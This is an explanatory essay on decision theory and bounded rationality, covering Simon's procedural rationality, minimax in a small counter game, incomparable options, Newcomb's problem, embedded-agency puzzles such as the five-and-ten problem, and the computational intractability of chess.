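# Whether predicting consequences is enough for good decisions when computation is limited

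## What does it mean to choose by predicted consequences?

Choosing by predicted consequences means working out what each available option would lead to, comparing the results, and taking the option with the best result. Decision theory, which studies how an agent with certain goals should choose, mostly starts from some version of this idea. So does game theory, which studies choices whose results also depend on what other people do. A consequence, also called an outcome, is everything that would follow from taking an option and that matters to the agent. The agent can be a person, a firm or a chess program.

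All such agents work under bounded computation, a limit on the time, memory or number of steps they can spend on a choice. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist, economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, spent much of his career studying how that limit affects the theory of rational choice, and much of the vocabulary comes from him.

### The parts of the choice

An agent that chooses by predicted consequences lists its options, predicts what each would lead to, ranks the predicted results, and picks the option whose result ranks highest. It can fail at any one of these steps while doing the others well. A walker who follows the highway because the path through the park never occurs to him has failed at listing. If he remembers the path but thinks it takes an hour when it takes ten minutes, he has predicted badly. Someone who takes a job for the salary, and finds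 a year later that she minds the lost evenings more than she likes the money, may have predicted everything correctly but ranked the results badly.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives much the same breakdown, with the example of a chess program that searches many moves ahead. It also describes how behaviour can suit its consequences very well without anyone having predicted them. A rat that has learned a maze repeats the turns that led to food last time, which works as long as the maze stays the same. The rat need not have forecast anything, even though an observer might say that it turns left in order to eat. The difference from prediction shows when the surroundings change. Natural selection, which also works without forecasting, shaped human desires around reproduction and did not adjust when people began to use birth control.

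Ranking takes more than an order of preference once the predictions are uncertain. Suppose someone prefers a sunny day at the beach to a day in a museum, and the museum to a wet day at the beach. With an even chance of rain, that order does not tell her where to go. She needs numbers for how much better one result is than another, which decision theorists call utilities, and she can then weight each utility by its probability:

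EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of option a, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. If the sunny beach is worth 10 to her, the museum 6 and the wet beach 0, the beach has an expected utility of 5 and she should go to the museum. If the museum is worth only 4, she should go to the beach, even though she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

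One claim about choosing by predicted consequences is that an agent would know what to do if it knew everything each of its options would lead to. Another is that an agent with limited computation should therefore spend its effort on predicting consequences.

The "therefore" connects claims about two different agents. The claim about complete knowledge describes an agent that has its predictions without computing them, while the claim about effort is advice for an agent that must compute each one. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* has an exercise that shows the difference. An agent can turn left, turn right, or first compute the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If computing reduces utility at all, the third option is generally worse than one of the other two, because it ends in a turn the agent could have made straight away. The principle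 that one should maximise expected utility identifies the best act without requiring anyone to calculate it.

This does not prove that calculating is a mistake. Before calculating, the agent may not know which turn is better, and, as Schwarz concedes, getting it right by luck hardly seems rational. The claim about effort could still be true if prediction achieves more for the same effort than anything else a limited agent could do. But that would have to be shown for particular agents and problems, because it does not follow from what an all-knowing agent would do.

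### What full rationality would require

Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a book on how organisations make decisions, describes three ways people fall short of full rationality. A fully rational agent would know all the consequences of each choice, but people's knowledge of consequences is always fragmentary. It would also value those consequences correctly, but because they lie in the future, people have to imagine what experiencing them would be like, and they do this imperfectly. Finally, it would choose among all possible alternatives, but people only ever think of a very few.

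These requirements cover predicting, ranking and listing. They don't include choosing, presumably because an agent that met them would only have to take the top-ranked option. Simon remarks in the book that if human rationality had no limits, the theory of administration "would be barren" and would shrink to the advice to choose whatever best achieves your goals. So he seems to have more or less accepted the claim about complete knowledge. His objection was that it doesn't help anyone who lacks that knowledge.

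EBSCO's reference article *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior* describes Simon's contrast between two figures. "Economic man" knows the consequences of every alternative and always chooses the best. "Administrative man" is closer to a real manager, who settles for a course of action that is good enough (Simon later called this satisficing). Such a manager still predicts consequences. According to Simon, people cope by treating a small part of the world as if it were a closed system, with few variables and a limited range of consequences, and reasoning within it.

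### The best act and a way of finding it

*From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) names two things people mean when they call a choice rational. A choice is substantively rational if it is the right one for the agent's goals and circumstances. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Economists had mostly used the first sense and psychologists the second, which Simon thought helped explain why they so seldom read each other's work.

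Simon's example is a shopper who wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories within bounds. The prices and contents of the foods determine the substantively rational answer, regardless of how the shopper thinks. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) points out that this is convenient for economists, because if they assume perfect rationality, they can deduce behaviour from the environment alone, without observing anyone. The procedural question is how to find the diet. Mathematicians have good methods for this problem, so it hardly matters which sense of "rational" one uses.

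Limited computation matters a great deal in the travelling salesman problem, where a salesman has to visit a number of cities by the shortest round trip. In principle he can find the shortest trip by measuring every possible one, but with 20 cities there are about 60 million billion of them. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such a problem has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions rather than a theory of best solutions. He was too pessimistic about this problem, because programs have since found provably shortest trips through tens of thousands of cities. They did it by ruling out huge groups of trips without measuring each one, so their success still supports his emphasis on efficient procedures.

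Simon had worked on a business version himself. He and three colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's monthly production level, where each decision affects later ones through the stock it leaves behind. A general method would have needed far too much computing, so they treated costs as if they followed a quadratic curve. This made the best plan easy to calculate, and they hoped it would also be a decent plan for the real factory. The rule is based on predicted consequences, but the predictions come from a model they knew was inaccurate.

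### Missing facts and missing computation

An agent may be unable to predict consequences because it lacks information or because it can't do enough computation with the information it has. In a card game, a player may not know which card lies face down, and no amount of thought will tell her. A chess player who knows the rules and can see the board has all the information that bears on the best move, but still doesn't know what that move is. Simon and Schaeffer (1992) write in *The game of chess* that "difficulty in chess is computational difficulty." Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) had already listed access to information and capacity to compute as separate limits.

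Schwarz imagines offering you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You want the money, you are able to say "181 and 457", and that answer follows from arithmetic you have known since school, but almost nobody would win the money.

A logically omniscient agent would know everything that follows from what it knows, without having to work it out. Simon observed that questions of computational efficiency do not arise for such an agent, since it has the conclusions as soon as it has the premises. Standard probability theory assumes this ability. If B follows from A, an agent must be at least as confident of B as of A, so anyone certain of the rules of arithmetic must also be certain of the factors of any number. Since 181 divides 82,717, a person who puts the chance of this at one in twenty breaks the rules of probability, even if she has no false beliefs about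 the world.

The remedies differ as well. Firms that lack facts about the future can buy better forecasts, hold spare stock or take out insurance. None of these helps the travelling salesman with a perfect map, who needs more time, a faster machine or a more efficient method.

Some failures fit neither description. In experiments that Simon reports, people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent one symbol and 30 per cent the other, and earn a reward for each correct guess. Always naming the more common symbol would be right 70 per cent of the time, but subjects hardly ever do that. They look for a pattern, name each symbol about as often as it appears, and are right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The better strategy needs almost no computation, so limited computing power does not fully explain why people choose badly.

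The claim about complete knowledge is plausible only if the agent already has the results of the computation, and so has none left to do. Chess players know the rules, and the rules determine what every sequence of moves leads to. If knowing the rules counted as knowing the consequences, the claim would be false, because people who know the rules often lose at chess.

### A game small enough to finish

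In a very small game an ordinary person can reach that position. Put five counters on a table. Ann moves first, then Bob, and so on in turn. Each takes one or two counters, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game tree, the branching diagram of all possible continuations, has eight complete lines of play:

```
5 counters, Ann to move
├─ Ann takes 1 (4 left)
│  ├─ Bob takes 1 (3 left)
│  │  ├─ Ann takes 1 (2 left)
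│  │  │  ├─ Bob takes 1, Ann takes 1     Ann wins
│  │  │  └─ Bob takes 2                  Bob wins
│  │  └─ Ann takes 2, Bob takes 1        Bob wins
│  └─ Bob takes 2 (2 left)
│     ├─ Ann takes 1, Bob takes 1        Bob wins
│     └─ Ann takes 2                     Ann wins
└─ Ann takes 2 (3 left)
   ├─ Bob takes 1 (2 left)
   │  ├─ Ann takes 1, Bob takes 1        Bob wins
   │  └─ Ann takes 2                     Ann wins
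   └─ Bob takes 2, Ann takes 1           Ann wins
```

Ann wins four of the eight endings and Bob wins the other four. Counting endings is a poor guide to Ann's first move, because it gives Bob's blunders the same weight as his good replies. Minimax avoids this by assuming, when it values a position, that both players always pick their best moves. A win for Ann is worth +1 and a loss is worth −1. A position is worth the largest of the values below it if Ann is to move, and the smallest if Bob is. The calculation works back from the endings to the first move, which game theorists call backward induction.

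Suppose Ann takes two, leaving three. If Bob takes one, she can take the remaining two and win. She could also take only one and lose, but minimax assumes that she won't, so the position is worth +1. If Bob takes two, she takes the last counter, which is also worth +1. Both of Bob's moves lead to +1, so leaving him three counters is worth +1.

Now suppose Ann takes one counter, leaving four. If Bob also takes one, Ann faces three counters. Whether she then takes one or two, Bob takes the rest and wins, so that position is worth −1 to her. If Bob takes two instead, Ann wins at once. Bob picks the move with the smaller value, so Ann's taking one is worth −1. She compares this with the +1 for taking two, and takes two.

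The same reasoning settles the game for any number of counters. A player to move wins if some move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and otherwise loses:

| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | loses |

The losing positions are the multiples of three. Whatever a player takes from one of these positions, the opponent can bring the total taken between them to three, which leaves a multiple of three again. Ann could therefore skip the tree and follow the rule of leaving a multiple of three whenever she can. With 32 counters, the complete tree has 3,524,578 lines of play, the table needs 33 entries, and the rule needs one division. All three methods lead her to take two, so they are substantively equivalent, though procedurally very different. A player who uses the rule predicts almost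 nothing, but somebody had to reason about consequences to show that the rule works.

Backward induction applies to chess, even though chess has no known rule of this sort and its tree is far too large for anyone to draw. Schwarz cites a 1913 proof by Ernst Zermelo that either White has a strategy that wins against any defence, or Black has one, or each side can force a draw. Nobody knows which of the three is true. Two players who were logically omniscient would know, and if they cared only about the result, they would have no reason to play. They would look at the starting position, and either they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign.

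## If every consequence were known, would the choice be settled?

Economists often describe choice as if everyone were like the two all-knowing chess players. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* sets out a model in which agents with complete knowledge choose the available alternative they rank highest.

The formal version starts with a finite set A of options, with at least one member. A function o gives each option a its outcome o(a), meaning what would happen if the agent took a. The agent also has a ranking of outcomes, where x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. The ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other (both may be, if they tie). It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. The claim is then:

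There is an option a* in A such that o(a*) ≽ o(a) for every a in A.

To prove this, suppose someone goes through the options in any order, compares the outcome of each with that of the option kept so far, and keeps whichever is at least as good. Completeness ensures that she can make every comparison, and finiteness ensures that she reaches the end of the list. By transitivity, the option she is left with is at least as good as all those she dropped. With infinitely many options, the claim can fail. For example, someone who will receive as many pounds as whatever whole number she names has no best number to name, even though she knows what each would bring.

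The proof is this short because its assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. It allows ties, and it doesn't show that anyone ought to take a top-ranked option, which would follow only if outcomes are all that matter.

### Outcomes that resist ranking

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s, called it "very dubious" whether assuming completeness was appropriate. The game theorist Robert Aumann later thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the theory's axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences.

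The best-known argument against completeness uses small improvements. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits it to Ronald de Sousa and says Joseph Raz later took it up. Her example is a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. Suppose that neither career is better than the other. If they were equally good, any improvement to the law career would make it better. But $1,000 more in salary doesn't seem to make law better than philosophy, so the careers were not equally good. If neither is better and they aren't equally good, it seems that they don't compare at all, and the proof fails at the step where the agent compares them. People who accept this conclusion think that learning more about how each career would turn out wouldn't help, because, in Chang's words, "even omniscience will not yield a true comparison".

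Chang uses a cup of coffee and a cup of tea to answer the objection that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the chooser just can't tell. Someone can taste both drinks and judge that neither tastes better to her. She can also judge that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing. A critic might accept this for drinks but not for careers, since people have no special authority on which career is better.

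For those cases Chang has a version that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Adding enough dollars to the law career makes it clearly better than the philosophy career, and taking enough away makes it clearly worse. If a single dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one, then at some salary in between, law is neither better nor worse. The two can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one.

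The premise about the dollar resembles the premise that one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap, which leads to absurd results when applied repeatedly. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness in this way, but Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, think that many of the supposed counterexamples do depend on it. In their view, people say that law is not at least as good as philosophy when they are entitled to say only that it is not definitely at least as good. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a positive argument based on ordinary inferences. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better" sounds valid, but if the two papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. The pattern sounds just as good with made-up adjectives, which suggests that it belongs to the logic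 of comparison.

This is decent evidence, and Dorr and colleagues conclude from it that there is almost always a single thing one ought to do. That conclusion is little help to the person choosing a career. Even if one career is best, she may know everything that would happen in both and still be unable to say which it is. The formal claim assumes she already has the ranking.

Chang herself doesn't think the careers are incomparable. She imagines a row of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. She argues that a small change in one respect should not make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, even if neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. She calls this fourth relation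 "on a par". Boot argues that small improvements support incomparability rather than parity, as Raz thought. The formal claim faces the same problem on either view, because neither career is at least as good as the other.

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better than it. A finite set of options always contains a maximal one as long as the ranking is transitive, even if some pairs are left unranked. Amartya Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* that reasoning about a choice can properly end with a maximal option. In the old story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them. Either haystack would have been a maximal choice, since neither ranked above the other and both were better than starving.

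This fallback can fail when someone makes several choices in a row. Suppose she holds the law career with the extra $1,000. She swaps it for philosophy, which is no worse, and then swaps philosophy for the original law career without the $1,000, which is no worse than philosophy. Each swap passes Sen's test, but together they leave her $1,000 poorer. To avoid this, she can't just compare the outcomes of the options in front of her; she has to plan both swaps together or remember what she has already given up.

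### Acts that seem wrong whatever follows

Suppose a woman can stop two strangers from breaking their promises, but only by breaking an equally serious promise of her own. If only the number of broken promises matters, she should break hers. Many people think she should keep it anyway. Philosophers use the word "constraint" for a rule that forbids an act even when the act would bring about a better result. If there are constraints, knowing and ranking the results isn't enough to tell her what to do.

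The usual reply, known as consequentializing, is to count violating the constraint as part of the outcome. If the woman breaks her promise, one consequence is that she has broken a promise. She can rank that outcome below one in which two strangers break theirs, which makes keeping her promise the better choice. If she must choose between breaking one promise today and breaking two next year, she may need a ranking that refers to the present as well as to herself.

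Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, counts breaking a promise as a consequence of what someone does, even though the act doesn't cause the breach in the way that a push causes a fall. He also includes what depends on the agent's attitude, such as the friendship one person gives another by acting out of a friend's concern. Two hospital visits could then look the same from outside but have different consequences, if only one visitor acts out of that concern.

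However, Pettit wouldn't call the woman's new ranking consequentialist, because he reserves the word for theories that rank outcomes from a neutral point of view and so give everyone the same aim. Her ranking gives special weight to her own promise, and each stranger would have to give the same weight to his own. Other philosophers use the word more widely. The choice of definition doesn't affect the formal claim, which requires only a ranking for the person who is choosing.

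Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories cannot be rewritten like this. On his definition, a consequentialist theory has to be neutral between agents, which already excludes the woman's ranking. It must also leave at least one permissible option in every choice. Some theories allow tragic dilemmas, in which whatever a person does is wrong. No ranking of the kind in the formal claim can reproduce that verdict, because a finite set of options always has at least one that ranks highest. Brown also requires, roughly, that the verdicts in different choices fit one ranking. No ranking fits a theory on which one should choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

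A defender could avoid the circle by describing outcomes more finely, so that "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" count as different outcomes. But each such repair makes the claim less informative. If an outcome can include any feature of an act that matters under any theory, then knowing the consequences includes knowing whether the act would be a betrayal or a theft, and the ranking of outcomes contains the whole of the agent's morality. The claim is still true, but nobody can use it to show that only results matter.

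### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the example of Professor Procrastinate in 1986. He is invited to review a book and is the best person for the job. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write it. Suppose he knows all of this, and also knows that his review would be worth 10, the other person's 5, and no review 0.

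If his options are to accept or to decline, then accepting leads to 0 and declining leads to 5, so he should decline. Philosophers who give this answer are called actualists, because they go by what the professor would actually do later. Possibilists say that he should accept, because he can accept and then write, which is worth 10. Only his own will would prevent it. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* lists Goldman as an actualist for a 1976 paper and as a possibilist for a 1978 paper.

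Both answers have problems. The possibilist's advice predictably leaves the book without a review, and the actualist's seems to excuse the professor from writing one because he is lazy. White describes a man who has come into money and announces that he will probably gamble it away, as if he were predicting somebody else's behaviour. Yet White also thinks that people have to manage their faults, which means predicting them. Someone who knows he will say something cruel if he phones his mother may do better not to call.

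White's solution is to allow such predictions but forbid people from using an expected failing to pursue something they would have to give up if they were better people. The professor could then decline for the sake of the book, but presumably not to get a free weekend. Pettit thinks the answer depends on how much control the professor can realistically assume he has over his future self.

Minimax is possibilist, since it assumes that a player will make her own best moves later. That assumption was reasonable for Ann with three counters on the table. But a chess player who knows that he always goes wrong in complicated positions might sensibly prefer a simple draw to a move that wins only with perfect play afterwards.

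More knowledge doesn't resolve the dispute, since the professor already knows what he would do. He still has to settle whether "accept and write" is one of his options, and the formal claim takes the list of options as given.

### When both players try to know

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin at the same time, without seeing the other's. If both coins show heads or both show tails, Ann wins a penny from Bob. If they differ, Bob wins a penny from Ann.

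| Ann shows | Bob shows | Winner | Who would rather have shown the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Ann | Bob |
| Heads | Tails | Bob | Ann |
| Tails | Heads | Bob | Ann |
| Tails | Tails | Ann | Bob |

Suppose Ann and Bob each know, before choosing, what showing heads or tails would lead to, and each pick the better side. Ann must then know which side Bob will show, so she shows the same side and the coins match. Bob must also know which side Ann will show, so he shows the opposite side and the coins don't match. The coins can't both match and not match, so at most one player can have this knowledge and act on it, however much computation is available.

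Chess avoids this problem because the players take turns. If Ann had to show her coin first, both players could know the consequences of their choices. She would know that she loses whichever side she shows, and Bob would see which side he needs to show to win.

Game theory's standard advice for the simultaneous game is to pick heads or tails at random, with equal chances. If Bob does this, Ann wins half the time whatever she shows, so her two options tie. The formal claim then permits either option, and even permits her to show heads every time, which would be a mistake against an opponent who might notice.

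In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online essay, Scott Garrabrant describes an opponent who can predict the probability p with which Ann will show heads, but not which side will come up. He shows heads if p is below one half and tails otherwise. Ann therefore wins with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so her best choice is p = ½. She has to compare ways of choosing, because she can't work out her chance of winning with heads until she knows how likely she was to show heads.

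### When the outcome depends on a prediction

Robert Nozick published a puzzle in 1969 that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take the closed box alone or take both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

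Under causal decision theory, the value of an act depends on what it causes. Her choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If q is the probability that the million is there, the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000q and both boxes are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so by this standard she should take both.

Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcomes one should expect on learning that she had done it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. On this theory, she should therefore take only the closed box. The expected-utility formula gives the same answer if P(o | a) is an ordinary conditional probability. Causal theorists replace that term with the probability that o would occur if she did a.

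So people can agree on every fact about the boxes and still disagree about what "the consequences of taking one box" are. Letting the player look inside doesn't help either. Once she knows what the closed box holds, she should take both boxes under both theories, because she gets an extra $1,000 either way. A good predictor would expect this and would have left the closed box empty. A player who is certain to look inside before choosing therefore does worse than one who takes only the closed box without looking.

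Such cases can also arise without predictors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a longer paper by Demski and Garrabrant, has an example with two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences. Whatever one decides, the other will decide too. Should either robot act as though it controlled both?

### Knowing what one will do

The formal claim treats the agent as being outside the world and already having a function o. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, so he can try out each sequence of buttons there and use the best. Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to affect. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, so she could in principle work it out in advance. She would then have to ask what would follow from acts that she knows she won't take.

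The paper's five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It looks for a proof that "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. If it finds none after a long search, it takes the ten.

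One would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it if the search is long enough, and because 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the five.
2. The world then pays out 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever comes after, so "if I take the ten I get 0" is true as well.
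4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own system of logic can prove this, because it needs only the two pieces of code.
5. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 says that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
6. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The proof contains no false statements. The agent has a true statement about each option and picks the option with the larger number, yet it ends up with the smaller bill. It doesn't know what would happen if it took the ten, and a true "if" statement in the logician's sense doesn't provide that knowledge. The formal claim still holds, because o(ten) is $10 regardless. But the case shows that an agent needs more than true "if" statements to know the consequences of its options, and there is no generally accepted account of what else it needs.

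Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the ten gives that act a probability of zero, so the probability of any result given the act is 0/0, which is undefined. The agent could avoid this by giving the act a small probability, but it may still misjudge what would happen if it took the act. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left.

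The agent could also try each act now and then at random and learn from the results. This works better, but a random act can have different results from a deliberate one. Someone who wants a job as a security guard might get away with a random theft, because nobody could have predicted it. But if she had already decided to steal, an interviewer who was a good judge of character would not hire her.

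This problem also affects formal models of knowledge. Game theorists and computer scientists often use logics in which whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that such logics become inconsistent once they can express sentences that refer to themselves, because Löb's theorem then makes everything provable. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this.

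People, by contrast, take the $10 without difficulty. Demski suggests that a person who knows she will take the $10 may also believe something absurd about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief does no harm because it is about the option she should reject anyway, whereas the agent in the example has an absurd belief about the better option.

Wolfgang Spohn in 1977 and Isaac Levi in 1997 held that the probability of one's own present choice can play no part in making it. White illustrates this with a man lying in bed who thinks he will probably stay there. If he takes this as a reason to get up, and it motivates him to do so, then he is no longer likely to stay and the reason disappears. Levi also claimed that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that a person who is still deciding cannot assign probabilities to what he will decide. Wlodek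 Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have argued against this stronger claim. White accepts the argument about the man in bed but notes that it covers only the choice someone is making now, so Professor Procrastinate can still predict, while answering a letter this morning, that he will be idle next month.

An agent that followed Levi would avoid the bad reasoning about the ten, because it would hold no belief about which bill it would take. But it is hard to keep an agent with complete knowledge from having such a belief. What a program will output is a matter of logic, so a logically omniscient agent that knows its own code already knows what it will choose. Logical omniscience, which let the chess players skip their calculations, makes it harder for this agent to consider its alternatives.

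One proposal, the chicken rule, is for the agent to take a different action whenever it proves which action it will take. If its logic proves only true statements, it can then never prove what it will do, because it would act differently and make the proved statement false. Garrabrant says that such an agent will eventually prove that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. But an agent with a patchy theorem prover might still fall into the same trap, by proving "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the five". The rule also works by keeping the agent from knowing its choice before it makes it, which is close to what Spohn and Levi thought deliberation required.

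### What is left of the claim

Knowing every consequence settles the choice if the agent has a fixed, finite list of options, a known result for each, and a complete and transitive ranking that includes everything the agent cares about. Each option must also have a well-defined result that doesn't depend on how somebody predicted the choice. If the ranking has gaps, the agent can still find an option that no other option beats.

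Chess comes very close to meeting these conditions. Each position has a limited number of legal moves, the players agree on how to rank a win, a draw and a loss, and each sees the other's move before replying. Philosophers have little to object to here except that a player may doubt his own later play. The claim guarantees that one of the legal moves is at least as good as all the others, and it gives a criterion for the best move, but it gives no procedure for finding out what any move leads to.

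## Why can chess not be played by examining every consequence?

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether one could define the value of a chess position without mentioning a "perfect player". According to what is now called Zermelo's theorem, in any position either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found that modern textbooks often misreport it. Some wrongly credit Zermelo with showing that the first player cannot lose. Others say he reasoned backwards from the end of the game, but that kind of proof seems to have first appeared in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Zermelo's argument also had gaps. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, credits the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár with proving the result in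 the late 1920s, for a wider class of games.

In the modern proof, we assume that a game is drawn once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, so every game ends. The value of a finished game is its result. Minimax then gives a value to any position whose possible next positions all have values. If some position never received a value, at least one of its next positions would have none either, and the same would be true of that position, so the game could go on forever. But every game ends, so every position has a value, including the starting position.

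This argument holds whether the starting position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so nobody can use it to choose a first move. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave an even clearer example in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He imagined chess with an extra rule that lets a player pass. White can then always get at least a draw. If he has a winning first move, he plays it. Otherwise he passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, with no winning move either. White then knows that he can avoid losing, but not whether to move a pawn or pass.

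### Counting games and counting positions

To find the move, one could in principle follow every line of play to its end and work back. Shannon estimated how many lines there are. Records of master games suggested that a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black can go about 30 × 30 = 900 ways, which he rounded to 10³. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side. The number of possible games is then

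(10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰

Without the rounding, the answer is nearer 10¹¹⁸. But the 40 moves last only until one player resigns, and a machine would have to continue to checkmate. Ten more moves by each side would multiply the total by 10³⁰.

Shannon imagined a machine that examines a million lines a second. It would need 10¹¹⁴ seconds, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, to examine every line. Shannon's paper gives the time as "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but far too low on his own figures. Hsu (2025) estimates in the lecture slides *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* that modern hardware is about 10⁸ times faster, which still leaves about 10⁹⁸ years.

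The number of positions is much smaller, because many games pass through the same position. White can advance the king's pawn and then the queen's pawn, or the other way round, and the board looks the same afterwards. In the counter game with 32 counters, 3,524,578 lines of play pass through only 33 positions. For chess, Shannon estimated the number of positions as

64! / (32! × (8!)² × (2!)⁶) ≈ 10⁴³

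Here 64! is the number of ways to arrange 64 different things on 64 squares. The divisors avoid counting arrangements that look alike more than once: 32! for the empty squares, 8! for each side's pawns, and 2! for each side's pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. The formula is crude because it assumes all 32 pieces are still on the board and includes impossible positions, such as those with pawns on the back row.

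Simon and Schaeffer give about 10⁴⁴ as the number of possible games. That is close to the usual figure for positions, but it is too low for games. With 30 moves to choose from each time, the number of different lines reaches 10⁴⁴ after about 30 plies, when each player has made only 15 moves and most games are far from over.

A program that remembered its results would have to work out each position only once. At a million positions a second, 10⁴³ positions would still take about 3 × 10²⁹ years, and no computer could store the results. Full lookahead is therefore still impractical, but 10¹²⁰ is far too high an estimate of the work it requires.

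### Could there be a shortcut?

A game with an enormous tree can still be easy to play. In the counter game, a player can ignore the tree and leave a multiple of three. Shannon mentions Nim, in which players take matches from several piles. A player can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above the other, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3, for example, become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Engineers had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly. Shannon thought that chess probably had no such formula, because its rules are arbitrary and complicated, but he offered no proof.

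The nearest thing to a proof that chess cannot be played by examining every consequence is a 1981 result by Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein. They studied generalized chess, in which the board has n × n squares and the number of pieces can grow with the board, and proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete.

A problem belongs to the class EXPTIME if some program can always solve it within 2^p(n) steps, where n is the size of the input and p is a polynomial, such as n² or n³. It is complete for the class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in EXPTIME, where "fast" means that a polynomial in n bounds the number of steps. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no fast method, so generalized chess, which is EXPTIME-complete, has none either. Unlike many claims about hard problems, this one doesn't depend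 on an unproved conjecture. It rules out any fast formula, like the one for Nim, that works on boards of every size.

The theorem describes how the work grows as the board grows, so it does not rule out a quick formula for the ordinary board, which is fixed at 64 squares. That board has a finite number of positions, so a player with a large enough table could look up the answer to any question about them in a fixed number of steps. We can't tell from the theorem how large the table must be or whether something shorter would do. The hard cases in the proof are also positions that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein designed on large boards, and we can learn little from them about the position in which every real game starts.

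Fraenkel and Lichtenstein also left out the fifty-move rule, which lets some games on large boards go on for an exponentially long time. A version of the rule that limited every game to a polynomial number of moves would put the problem in a class called PSPACE, and nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE lacks a fast method. The theorem is still good evidence that chess has no simple method for perfect play, but the belief that nobody can solve 8-by-8 chess rests mostly on the number of positions and the fact that nobody has so far found a way to avoid searching through them.

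### Games with known results

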